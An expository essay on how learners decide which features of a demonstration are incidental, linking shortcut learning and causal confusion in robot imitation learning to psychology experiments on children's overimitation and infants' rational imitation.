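# Teaching imitators which features of a demonstration are incidental

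## Why a demonstration does not say which of its features matter

Imitation is learning to do something by watching somebody else do it. Psychologists have studied it mostly in children and animals. Engineers use it to train machines, under the name imitation learning, because showing a task is often easier than specifying it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly a robot should grip a wet cup. This would be hard to write down, but a person can pick up the cup while sensors record the movement. Such a recording, or a performance that the learner watches, is called a demonstration, and the person or program that gives it is called the expert.

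Every demonstration includes details that are not part of what it is meant to teach. For example, the expert may use her left hand or pause to scratch her nose, and the ceiling lamp may be on. A feature of the demonstration or its setting is intended if the demonstrator's purpose requires the learner to keep it or respond to it, and incidental otherwise. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists "What should we learn to imitate?" among the first questions a designer has to answer, and describes picking out the relevant parts of the expert's behaviour as a central challenge.

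Learners can misjudge which features matter in two ways. They may copy a useless action, as children do when they repeat an adult's pointless steps on a puzzle box. Psychologists call this overimitation. Or they may tie a useful action to the wrong cue, like a driving program that brakes when the dashboard brake light is on. People often avoid both errors. Hodges (2014), in *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, reviews experiments in which children completed an action that an adult had started but not finished, and left out a word that a puppet had repeated by mistake. Copying some parts of a demonstration and leaving out others, based on cues about their purpose, is called selective imitation.

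### From recordings to a policy

Imitation learning produces a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The rule is usually a neural network. The simplest way to obtain one is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. An engineer collects pairs (x, a), where x is an observation, such as a camera image, and a is the action the expert took at that moment. She then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the following sum as small as possible:

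−Σ log π_θ(a | x)

Here π_θ(a | x) is the probability that the network assigns to action a on observation x, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The loss shrinks as the network puts more probability on the expert's actions, and it has no term for the expert's reasons.

Behavioural cloning is simple but important in practice. Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on behavioural cloning and imitation learning. Many of the largest robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers build these models on a pretrained image-and-text model and often adapt them to a new job by fine-tuning, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning a language model on sample answers is also behavioural cloning, where the observation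 is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

The sum above scores the network only on observations from the expert's own runs. Once the policy controls the robot, its own actions affect what the camera shows next. If the gripper closes slightly off centre, the next image may be one that no demonstration contains, and training never tested the policy's output on such an image. If a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of earlier steps, it has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%, of completing a hundred-step task without error. After the first error, it may encounter situations unlike those in the demonstrations. A difference between the situations met in training and those met in use is called a distribution shift. It can result from the policy's own errors or from a change in the environment, such as moved furniture.

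### The red cup on the left

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to fetch a red cup. She records 100 demonstrations in which she guides its arm to the red cup, always with the red cup on the left of the table and a blue cup on the right. The rules "take the red cup" and "reach left" fit her recordings equally well.

Suppose that slips make the recorded action go against the engineer's rule 5% of the time. A recording of the arm going to the red cup on the left then has probability 0.95 under either rule. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the data's probability under one to its probability under the other. That ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, for each recording, so even odds stay even after any number of demonstrations.

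Now she swaps the cups and records one more demonstration, in which the arm goes right, to the red cup. The probability of this is 0.95 if the rule is "take the red cup" and 0.05 if the rule is "reach left", since the move would then have to be a slip. One such demonstration therefore moves even odds to 19 to 1 in favor of "take the red cup". A second, with an independent chance of a slip, would move them to 361 to 1.

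These are the odds for an ideal reasoner considering two rules with no prior preference between them. A neural network, by contrast, is trained to reduce average error, and a policy that always reaches left still agrees with 100 of the 101 recordings. Networks also have something like prior preferences. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents in a simulated room to pick the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could use any of these features to identify it. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature, and the agents tended to choose by colour, the easiest of the three. They had learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, but the ambiguity was the same. If the cup-fetching robot started with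 a comparable bias, say 100 to 1 in favour of "reach left", that rule would still be ahead by about 5 to 1 after one crossed demonstration, and it would take a second to make the red-cup rule more likely.

Lampinen and colleagues use a crossed test, which pairs features in combinations never seen in training so that the intended rule and its rival give different answers. Without one, the engineer cannot detect the problem, because if she set aside twenty of her original recordings to check the policy, both rules would fit them. If the network has settled on "reach left", it has learned a shortcut, an incidental feature used in place of the intended one because it predicts equally well in training.

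Real tasks have many more than two candidate rules. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a robot arm carried a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. A path that curves around the laptop might mean that the arm should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or just move in curves. For each of five properties of the path, a simulated user wanted more of it, wanted less of it or was indifferent. That allows 3^5 − 1 = 242 different preferences, excluding indifference to all five, and one demonstration will usually fit many of them.

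Park and Levine have evidence that a large volume of realistic data cannot be relied on to show which features matter, even though real recordings vary more than the ones in the cup example. They built simulated manipulation tasks with a scripted expert that can produce unlimited fresh demonstrations, and trained policies on inputs that carried identical information and differed only in scale. For example, they made the position coordinates ten times larger or ten times smaller. The training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable, but the success rates differed substantially. Park and Levine are "relatively confident" that this is because the policies extend differently to situations outside the demonstrations. To support this explanation, they measured each policy's distance from a fresh expert plan in the states that the policy itself had reached, and this distance tracked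 success better than the ordinary validation error did.

### The condition that a good policy meets

The intuition behind the cup example has a standard formal statement. Write u for the intended features and v for the incidental ones. A policy that relies only on what matters satisfies

p(a | u, v) = p(a | u)

The equation means that once u is known, learning v as well does not change the probability of any action. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define an ideal policy, and counts any policy that violates it as having learned a shortcut.

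For each cup on the table, let a be the choice between grasping it and leaving it, u its colour and v its side. "Take the red cup" slips 5% of the time, so it grasps a red cup with probability 0.95 on either side, and the equation holds. "Reach left" grasps a red cup with probability 0.95 on the left but 0.05 on the right, so the equation fails.

Training is liable to go wrong when u and v are correlated in the data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) writes this condition as p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) p_train(v). Over the engineer's 100 original demonstrations, half of all cups are red and half stand on the left. If colour and side were independent, a quarter of the cups would be both red and on the left, but half of them are. The single swap that satisfied the ideal reasoner lowers this share only to 49.5%. Swapping the cups in every second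 demonstration would lower it to a quarter, and side would then carry no information about which cup to take.

Correlation makes a shortcut possible but not certain. According to Tong and colleagues, the incidental feature must also be easier for the network to learn than the intended one. A background that fills most of the image is a likely shortcut.

### Watching a value and setting it

Correlations of this kind often come from a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated even though neither causes the other. Suppose the engineer's laboratory records in two shifts of equal size. The morning shift works by daylight and is always told to fetch the red cup. The afternoon shift turns on the ceiling lamp and is always told to fetch the blue one. Because the shift influences both the lamp and the instruction, the lamp predicts the cup perfectly in the recordings,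 although no demonstrator paid attention to the lamp.

Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning distinguishes two probabilities that are easy to confuse here. The first, p(blue | lamp on), is how often the expert takes the blue cup in recordings where the lamp happens to be on, which is always. The second, p(blue | do(lamp on)), is how often she would take it if somebody switched the lamp on regardless of the shift. She would then take it half the time, because switching on the lamp would not change the morning's instructions. The notation do(x) denotes an intervention, which means setting a variable regardless of what normally determines it, to see what depends on it.

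Behavioural cloning estimates how the expert's actions correlate with the observed states, but a robot in a new setting needs to know how the expert's action would change if we intervened to set the current state. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) poses this question. According to the paper, a policy can predict the expert very well from observed correlations and still be brittle once the process behind those correlations changes.

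*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) applied this analysis to behavioural cloning. It pointed out that in driving and similar tasks the previous moment is always a confounder, because what the driver just saw and did influences both what the camera shows now and what she does next. A cloned policy may then rely on something that correlates with the expert's action but did not cause it, a failure called causal confusion or causal misidentification. Such a policy can look faultless on held-out recordings, because the same correlations hold there. The paper also notes that observation alone cannot, in general, establish what causes what, so some further information has to come from outside the recordings.

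### Incidental to what?

To use the equation, someone must already have sorted the features into u and v. Knowing what caused the expert's behaviour is not enough to do this. Suppose a pianist walks on stage, bows, sits down and plays. An experiment with and without an audience would show whether her bow depends on the audience, but not whether a pupil should bow. Given the same recording, a pupil who wants to learn the piece can ignore the bow, because it doesn't affect the sound, while a pupil learning to give a recital needs to learn it.

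Hodges points out that in research on imitation, the experimenter decides whether a copy must use the same hand or the same coloured ball to count, and that this decision draws on history, function and purpose. Ritual is the extreme case because, as *Religion and Morality* puts it, no physical account can, even in principle, connect a ritual's actions to its stated goals. Children seem alert to the difference between ritual and practical actions. *An experimental examination of object-directed ritualized action in children across two cultures* summarises an experiment by Watson-Jones and colleagues in which adults handled pegs and blocks in front of children aged three to six. Some of the adults made deliberate, stylised movements that left everything as it had been at the start. The children copied these more than ordinary, practical sequences, and explained what they had done by appeal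 to convention. A likely reason, given in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, is that a child can judge each step against a practical goal, such as getting a reward out of a box, but without such a goal the manner of acting can itself look like the goal.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that some machine learning tasks require the expert's precise path, while others require only the same result. A designer who hasn't specified which of these a task requires hasn't yet said which features of the demonstration are incidental.

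### What can settle the matter

A learner can separate the intended features of a demonstration from the incidental ones using better-chosen demonstrations or various forms of corrective feedback. Corrective feedback here means any signal, given alongside or after a demonstration, about what to keep or drop.

- Varied demonstrations break the correlation at its source, as when the red cup stands sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.
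- Outcomes show whether an attempt achieved its purpose, so that a robot which reaches left and comes back with the blue cup has evidence against its rule.
- Marked mistakes tell the learner which parts of a recording the demonstrator would take back, such as the moment when her sleeve knocked over a glass.
- Corrections of the learner's own attempts supply the right action in situations that the expert would never have got into, and DAgger, the best-known method of this type, has the expert label the states that the robot reached and then retrains the policy on the enlarged set.
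- Explanations name the feature that matters, and when Lampinen and colleagues trained their agents to predict explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture, the agents went by the named feature in more than 85% of crossed tests.

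## Children who copy the useless steps on a puzzle box

Psychologists usually study overimitation with a puzzle box that holds a reward. An adult gets the reward out through a series of steps, some of which do nothing. When the box is transparent, the learner can see which steps are useless, so she should have an easier task than the robot that could not tell "take the red cup" from "reach left". Preschool children still copy the useless steps, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out.

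### One box opaque, one transparent

The first systematic test came from Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. They built two boxes, identical except that one was transparent. Each had a hole in the top, under a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a small door. Only the front hole led to the reward, because a barrier inside the box blocked any stick inserted from above. The tube holding the reward was opaque in both boxes, so a learner could not simply aim for the reward.

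An experimenter hit the bolt three times with a metal rod, moved the bolt aside and pushed the rod into the top hole until it struck the barrier. Then she opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and drew out the reward. Only the steps at the front were necessary. Each learner watched this three times before the first attempt and once before each of two more attempts, then repeated the procedure with the other box. Half started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one.

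Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda worked for food, and sixteen children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland worked for a sticker. Horner and Whiten counted how often each learner put the rod into either hole, and worked out what share of these insertions went into the useless one on top. The medians were:

| Learners | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
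| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the whole routine, and dropped the top part almost entirely once they could see that it did nothing. Those that began with the transparent box mostly went on ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque, so they seem to have remembered what they had seen. In two further tests, the same animals chose between two rakes, only one of which could bring in the food. They usually chose correctly, both when the wrong rake would miss the food and when a clear barrier blocked it, so they probably understood why the rod in the top hole was useless.

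Copying every step on the opaque box is sensible, because a learner who cannot see the barrier cannot know that knocking on it is pointless. *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, therefore reserves the term "overimitation" for copying steps that the learner could see were unnecessary.

By that definition, the children overimitated heavily. They left nothing out, whichever box came first, and even moved the bolt and the door the way they had seen. Horner and Whiten had tried to discourage this. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that the game was about copying, and they were eager to show her how well they could copy. In the main experiment she therefore told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera recorded. The children typically put the bolt and door back before calling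 her, which removed the visible traces of their copying. Children who wanted to show off their accuracy would have had little reason to do this.

### Children trained to spot the silly step

The word "overimitation" comes from Lyons, Young and Keil's *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), in which they tried hard to stop children from copying useless steps. Their first experiment began with a lesson for 63 children aged three to five. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar transparent containers, nearly always adding a pointless step. With a plastic jar, for example, he tapped the side with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each container he asked which actions he had needed and which had been silly. He praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones by showing that the dinosaur came out without the extra step. For the last two containers he gave no feedback,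 to see what the children had learned. Of the children aged four and over, 76% got both right, compared with 41% of the younger ones.

The test followed immediately. The experimenter brought in an unfamiliar, largely transparent object and retrieved a toy turtle from it, including one or more useless steps among the useful ones. He told the child that she could get the turtle out however she wanted, then left. A comparison group of 62 children had the same lesson but had to find the turtles without watching him.

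Lyons and colleagues compared the odds of working the useless mechanism (the probability of doing it divided by the probability of not doing it) between children who had watched the adult and children who had not. The odds were 147 times as high among those who had watched for the Puzzle Box, 22 times as high for the Cage and 5 times as high for the Dome. Children who had done best in the lesson copied as much as the rest. They could see that a feather does not open a jar, but they did not apply this to a bolt on an unfamiliar box. Every child had the lesson, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and the lesson may have reduced copying somewhat without coming near to ending it.

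The experimenter next told the children that the study was over and gave them a prize. Then he pretended to remember that his assistant sometimes forgot to put the turtles back, and asked each child to check because he was in a hurry to prepare for the next participant. The children now had a practical reason to be quick, and the experiment appeared to be over. Copying fell considerably on the Puzzle Box, where it had been strongest, but not significantly on the Cage or the Dome. Even on the Puzzle Box, children still worked the useless mechanism four times as often as a comparison group who had never watched the demonstration. Together with the odds ratio of 6.9 that Lyons and colleagues give for this comparison, that implies that roughly half of the children still did it, against about one in eight in the comparison group.

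Another 29 children got a direct warning. The experimenter reminded them of the feather, said that he might do something equally "silly and extra" with the new object, and told them to do only what they had to. He repeated this after the demonstration and left the room. The children copied about as often as those who had received no warning. The warning did not eliminate the copying, but it may have reduced it modestly, because with so few children, divided between two objects, only a large reduction would have reached statistical significance.

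Children sometimes copied a useless step without copying the adult's method. On the Cage, the useless step was turning a metal basket, and some children saw the adult turn it by an awkward handle near the axis. Of those who copied the turn, 78% found an easier way to do it, such as using the handle on the side.

### Visitors who did not know that anyone was watching

A child in a laboratory may copy the useless steps because the setting is unusual and an adult is deliberately showing her something. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put the transparent box among the games in a public science area at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor began playing with the game next to it, a researcher dressed as another visitor went up to the box. She slid out the bolt, knocked the rod against the false ceiling, then opened the door and pulled out a laminated note. She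 laughed as she read it, put everything back and walked off. She did not speak to the visitor.

Of 100 people who had seen the useless sequence demonstrated, 84 copied all or part of it. Only 18 of 121 people who came to the box without a demonstration did any of it. When asked afterwards, none had realised they were in an experiment. Adults copied as much as children, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overimitation is an error people grow out of.

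The researchers did not assign visitors to the two groups at random. Some visitors who were meant to see the demonstration started on the box too early, so the researchers moved them to the comparison group. They also counted only people who got the note, so both figures leave out anyone who gave up. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference between 84% and 15%.

### Three explanations and their tests

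Lyons and colleagues think children misunderstand how the box works. On their account, called automatic causal encoding, a child who sees an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object assumes, without deciding to, that every step is causally necessary. Others have since modelled such inferences in Bayesian terms. Assuming this is usually a good way to learn about tools whose workings are hidden, but it misleads the child when an experimenter adds a useless step on purpose. If the child believes the step is needed, a warning to do only what is needed won't help.

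A child's belief that a useless step is mechanically necessary should have limits, because even infants expect that one object can't mechanically move another without contact. Lyons and colleagues tested this with the Igloo, an object in two halves. An adult performed the useless step on one half and the useful step on the other. When a connector joined the halves, many children copied both steps. Without the connector, children performed the useless step no more than those who had seen no demonstration. A general urge to copy, or to please the adult, would have led children to perform the step in both versions. However, the comparison included only 29 children and barely reached significance (p = 0.04).

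Other children have copied steps they knew were pointless. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used familiar objects so that children had little to misunderstand, but 62% of the children copied a useless action at least once, and older children did so more. Afterwards, the children who had copied the action rated it as sillier than those who had not. In an experiment by Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011), which Hoehl and colleagues describe, five-year-olds could explain why the useful step was necessary, but many who meant to perform the useless one as well said they did not know why. Their answers give the causal account little support, although the children may have had causal beliefs they could not put into words.

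Kenward, Karlsson and Persson proposed that children take the demonstration as showing how one ought to do the task. On this view, the useless step is part of the activity, and a child who leaves it out has done the activity wrongly. Footballers likewise move the ball with their feet because the rules require it, even though they know carrying it would be easier.

These accounts all predict that a child will copy, so watching whether she copies cannot distinguish between them. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, therefore looked at what children do when somebody else leaves the step out. A child who thinks the step is necessary to ring a bell may object at first but should stop once the bell has rung without it, whereas a child who thinks the step is a rule would still have reason to object.

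The study tested 95 children aged three and five with three games. In one, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which had no effect, and then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. For half of the children, she described this as ringing the bell. For the others, she first showed that the apparatus could ring, then said she would do something else, called "daxing", and repeated the same steps. After each child took a turn, a puppet played twice, once with the useless step and once without it.

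Children protested in 29% of the games when the puppet left out the useless step, but hardly ever when it included the step. About half of the children protested at least once. Most of the clear protests used the language of rules, such as telling the puppet that it must play a certain way. Protest was more common when the adult had called the game daxing, and this difference remained when Keupp and colleagues counted only protests made after the bell had rung. The puppet had made deliberate mistakes in a warm-up to encourage the children to correct it, which probably raised the number of protests. But the warm-up cannot explain why the children corrected the puppet for leaving out the step and not for including it.

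After seeing the puppet succeed without the useless step, the children copied the step somewhat less often, but all but one still copied it in at least one game. This is strong evidence against causal confusion as the whole explanation. It doesn't show that every child who copies is following a rule, because half of them never protested. Children also don't follow such a rule regardless of the consequences. Hoehl and colleagues describe a later experiment by Keupp's group in which children copied less if the useless step made the experimenter lose a valuable item.

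According to the affiliation account, children copy in order to be like the demonstrator or to get on with her. Hoehl and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and Blank (2011) in which two adults opened a container, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left and the other handed the container to the child. Children included the useless steps only if the adult who had performed them stayed, so they evidently knew both ways to open the container and chose according to who was present. But a wish to be like the adult doesn't explain why a child would scold a puppet, unless the child also thinks that everybody should be like the adult. The account also doesn't readily explain why the zoo visitors copied a stranger who had ignored them and walked away.

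A more direct test of affiliation has so far found no link to copying. *I wanna be like you* (2025) tested 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months, about the age when overimitation first appears. The infants watched an experimenter open boxes with one irrelevant step each, such as tapping the lid, and could score up to three points for copying. A separate task measured whether they preferred a human to a robot, as a sign of their general attachment to their own group. The two scores were unrelated. This is only weak evidence against the affiliation account, because preferring people to robots is quite different from wanting to be like a particular person, and a three-point scale can be too coarse to show a weak relationship.

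### When the same child copies more or less

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains overimitation. Children sometimes want to learn how a thing works and sometimes want to do as others do, and the situation affects which matters more. This would explain why children ignored the disconnected half of the Igloo but copied steps on the separate boxes used by Keupp and colleagues. With the Igloo, they were alone and had just had the lesson in which the experimenter praised them for spotting silly actions. In the bell game, the adult stayed in the room, though she turned away and pretended to write. Hoehl and colleagues found the same pattern in other studies. Children often drop steps that could not physically affect the reward when nobody is there, and copy them when social pressure is greater.

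Some findings conflict even under similar conditions. McGuigan and Robertson (2015) also observed children of about preschool age after the experiment had officially ended. The majority had overimitated earlier, but the children now switched to the efficient method, unlike most of those in the study by Lyons and colleagues. Hoehl and colleagues suspect that playful laboratory settings generally inflate the rate of copying, because children there may feel that they should do well or want to prove that they paid attention.

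*Watch me* (Bach and Pauen, 2026) supports this suspicion. In the study, 160 German children aged four and five tried to get a cookie out of a transparent jar with a screw lid after an adult had shown them both useful and useless actions. Half of the children did this in a laboratory with an unfamiliar experimenter, and half at home with a parent or other caregiver. In each setting, some adults introduced the actions as the way it should be done, and the others used neutral words. The normative wording increased copying in the laboratory but had no effect at home. Neither the wording nor the setting made a significant difference on its own. Because the setting and the demonstrator changed together, the cause could be the unfamiliar room or the unfamiliar adult. Children may well listen more closely for rules from a stranger than from a parent whose habits they already know.

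Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* that this kind of ambiguity is common in the field. Most experiments involve a puzzle box and an adult whom the child has just met, and researchers rarely describe how the two got acquainted. Many children ask questions or comment during the task, and the replies may influence what they do. Rewards also differ, and a child who badly wants a sticker may take more care to repeat everything. Coding is often crude. If the adult tapped the box three times, a child who taps it once or five times gets the same score as one who taps three times, and the order of the steps may not count.

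For the same reason, the percentages from different experiments measure different things. Horner and Whiten's 80% is a share of tool insertions, the 84% at the zoo is a share of people, and Keupp and colleagues used shares of games. Comparing conditions within an experiment is safer than asking how much children overimitate in general.

### What gets children to drop the step

The warning that Lyons and colleagues gave was a weak correction because it told children that one of the steps might be useless but not which one. Marking the useless step itself works better. Hoehl and colleagues report that children do not copy useless actions that the adult presents as accidental. This fits Horner and Whiten's suggestion that children copy what looks purposeful, as when infants switch on a lamp with their head.

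An efficient demonstration can also work well, particularly if it comes first. In experiments by Schleihauf and colleagues (2018), which the review describes, five-year-olds who first saw an adult use only the necessary action performed none of the useless ones. A second adult then showed them a longer sequence that included useless actions. A few children copied some of these, but the group as a whole performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

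If children see the inefficient demonstration first, whether they later drop the useless steps depends largely on who corrects it. In a 2014 experiment by Hoehl and four colleagues, an adult who talked to the children taught them a long sequence, and another adult then showed them a short one. The children switched to the short sequence when the second adult also addressed them. When she was a stranger who didn't speak to them or look at them, they kept performing the useless steps, even though they were alone and free to get the reward as they liked.

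The order of the two demonstrations should not matter to someone who only wants to know how the box works, because seeing the reward come out without the extra steps is equally informative whether it happens first or second. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that children learn from the first demonstration what the task is about. If it is short, the task is to get the reward, and extra steps shown later are a poor way to do that. If it is long, following the demonstrated steps may seem to be the point, and when a silent stranger later shows a shortcut, children still don't know whether they are allowed to take it.

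Letting children discover an efficient method for themselves has had mixed results. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) found that five-year-olds who had explored the container on their own were later less likely to adopt useless steps than those who had started by watching a puppet. In a study by Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), however, children who had discovered an efficient method gave it up after an adult showed them a more complicated one. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* found that children copied useless steps more if they had previously been unsuccessful, and also if the adult used the same tool for the useless and the useful steps. When a stick eventually gets the reward out, the earlier taps with it probably seem useful too.

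Knowing that there is a second solution also makes children choosier about whom they copy. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children at first copied a kind and an unkind demonstrator equally, but once they knew of more than one way to do the task, they preferred the kind demonstrator's method. A demonstrator's apparent expertise can also matter. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, a person who had been taught about the box used an inefficient method, while an untaught person used a more efficient one. The six- and seven-year-olds copied the inefficient method more than they did when neither person had been taught, but the four- and five-year-olds did not.

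Seeing most demonstrators skip a useless action can also help children leave it out. Evans (2018) showed children aged four to six several demonstrators and varied how many of them performed a useless action. The children tended to follow the majority when it left the action out, but did not follow it in the same way when it performed the action.

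## Infants and the lamp switched on with the head

A demonstrator can also show that part of a demonstration is incidental while she is giving it. The learner may see what forced her to act as she did, or hear her exclaim when something goes wrong. Psychologists have tested both signals on infants between about 12 and 18 months old, who are too young to follow a longer explanation.

The best-known of these experiments builds on one by Andrew Meltzoff (1988). Infants aged 14 months watched an adult lean forward and light up a box by touching it with the forehead. A week later, 8 of 12 infants did the same, but none of the infants who had not seen the demonstration did. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, found this puzzling, because it is easier to touch a box by hand and infants of that age already seem to notice whether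 an action is efficient. In earlier experiments by Gergely's group, infants aged 9 to 12 months saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight, which suggests the pointless jump surprised them.

Perhaps Meltzoff's infants had noticed that the adult could have used her hands and didn't. To test this, Gergely and colleagues had an adult ask for a blanket before she lit a lamp with her forehead. In one condition she pretended to be freezing and held the blanket around her with both hands. In the other she put it over her shoulders and left her hands free. When the infants returned a week later, 9 of the 13 who had seen the adult with her hands free copied the head touch, compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen her with her hands occupied. The 2002 journal version gives these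 results as 69% and 21%. The conference paper gives 75% and 27%, which do not match its own counts.

### What busy hands explain

Gergely and colleagues call this rational imitation. They assume that infants expect people to choose the most efficient means available. If the adult uses her head even though her hands are free, the infant infers that using the head must have some advantage and is worth trying. If her hands are busy, he infers that using her head was the best she could do, and that he can use his own hands because they are free.

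The odds from the red cup example express the same inference. Suppose an adult with free hands would use her head 90% of the time if doing so had an advantage and 1% of the time if it had none. Seeing her use her head multiplies the odds of an advantage by 90, from 1 to 20 up to 4.5 to 1. If her hands are busy, she will use her head whether or not it has an advantage, so the head touch isn't evidence about how best to light a lamp and the odds stay at 1 to 20.

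The infants did not behave as if they needed their heads to light the lamp. All of them touched it by hand at least once, and 9 of the 12 who copied the head touch had already lit the lamp by hand. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants were trying to find out what was special about the head, or wanted to remind the adult of her funny action.

Infants might also have left out the head touch because they had forgotten it. But of the 11 infants who saw the adult with her hands busy and did not copy the head touch, 6 pointed at her, often smiling or giggling. They evidently remembered something odd about her, but it could have been the blanket rather than the head touch.

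### The blanket as a distraction

A woman wrapped up to the neck looks strange, which may distract an infant from what she does with her head. In the original experiment, busy hands and a strange appearance always went together, just as red and left did in the recordings of the cup. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, separated the two. They assigned 58 infants to four groups and gave them the lamp straight after the demonstration.

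Two groups repeated the original conditions and reproduced the original effect, with 71.4% of infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 28.6% when they were busy. In the third group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant by kicking. Her hands were plainly unavailable, so rational imitation predicts little copying. But the infants were used to the blanket by the time she lit the lamp, and 73.3% copied her. In the fourth group, her hands were free, but she placed two boxes with red smiley faces beside her. Copying fell to 53.3%, which did not differ significantly from either original condition.

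Beisert and colleagues conclude that distraction explains the effect and that rational imitation cannot. The third group is good evidence against rational imitation, but it had only 15 infants, and if two fewer had copied, the difference from the original busy-hands group would not have been significant. Infants who had just spent several minutes playing with someone who kicked the ball might also have thought the game was to do things without hands. The smileys provide even weaker evidence than the third group.

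Attention may not limit copying in this way. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* cites several studies of children under two in which how long they looked at an action did not predict whether they copied it. But looking time may not show what an infant notices, because an infant can look at the adult for a long time and still take in mainly the blanket.

### Where the adult puts her hands

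Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering from the original team, proposed in 2011 that copying depends on posture. Infants who bend down to a lamp put their hands on the table for balance. An adult does the same when her hands are free but not when she is clutching a blanket, so only the hands-free movement matches one that infants can make themselves. Paulus and colleagues call the effect of this match "motor resonance".

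They tested the idea with new versions of the demonstration. In one, the adult rested her hands on the table but held a ball in each, so they were busy. In another, her hands were free but raised in the air. In a third, a large button held the blanket together and her free hands hung underneath it. The table compares the three accounts on these versions and on the two that Beisert and colleagues added.

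| What the adult did | Rational imitation predicts | Distraction predicts | Posture predicts | Infants copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held a blanket the infants were used to | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Often (73.3%) |
| Left her hands free, with smileys on the table | Often | Less often | Often | 53.3% |
| Held two balls on the table | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |
| Raised her free hands in the air | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
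| Hid her free hands under a buttoned blanket | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

The distraction explanation fits the results best, but Beisert and colleagues applied it to the last three versions after the results were known. They had to judge that raised hands distract infants, and that balls do not because the adult had already played with them. Another experiment by Paulus and colleagues favours the posture explanation. They mounted the lamp so that infants could lean forward without supporting themselves, and the difference between free and busy hands disappeared. If the blanket reduced copying by distracting infants, it should have done so there too.

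Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) defend rational imitation in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. They argue that infants may not know what a button is for and may have thought the adult's hidden hands were holding the blanket. This is plausible, although the adult had used her hands beforehand to show that they were free. They do not discuss the conditions with the balls or the raised hands, in which the infants could see the adult's hands.

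In another version, the adult first touched the lamp by hand without effect and then lit it with her head. Few infants copied her, although using the head now seemed to be the only way to light the lamp. Buttelmann and Zmyj reply that rational imitation makes no clear prediction here, because the infant faces the same constraint as the adult. But Gergely and colleagues had said that infants should copy an efficient action when they share the adult's constraints. Buttelmann and Zmyj argue more convincingly that infants who tried the lamp by hand may have thought it was broken, because the experimenters handed it over switched off.

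### A replication that found no difference

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) report in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* that a later replication with 34 infants again found far more copying when the hands were free (65% versus 24%). The difference was much smaller when the adult neither spoke to nor looked at the infant.

Heimann and colleagues found no difference between infants who had seen covered hands and those who had seen visible hands. They tested 30 infants aged about 16 months in a laboratory and 33 aged about 13 months at home or in day care, and gave them the lamp after a delay of 10 to 30 minutes. Across both samples, 17 of the 37 infants who had seen covered hands copied the head touch, as did 12 of the 26 who had seen visible hands, or 46% in each case. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 25 percentage points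 on either side of zero. This excludes an effect as large as the original 48 points under these conditions, but not one of 20 points. An experiment would need nearly 100 infants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect, and no group in the experiments by Gergely, Beisert or Heimann had more than 20.

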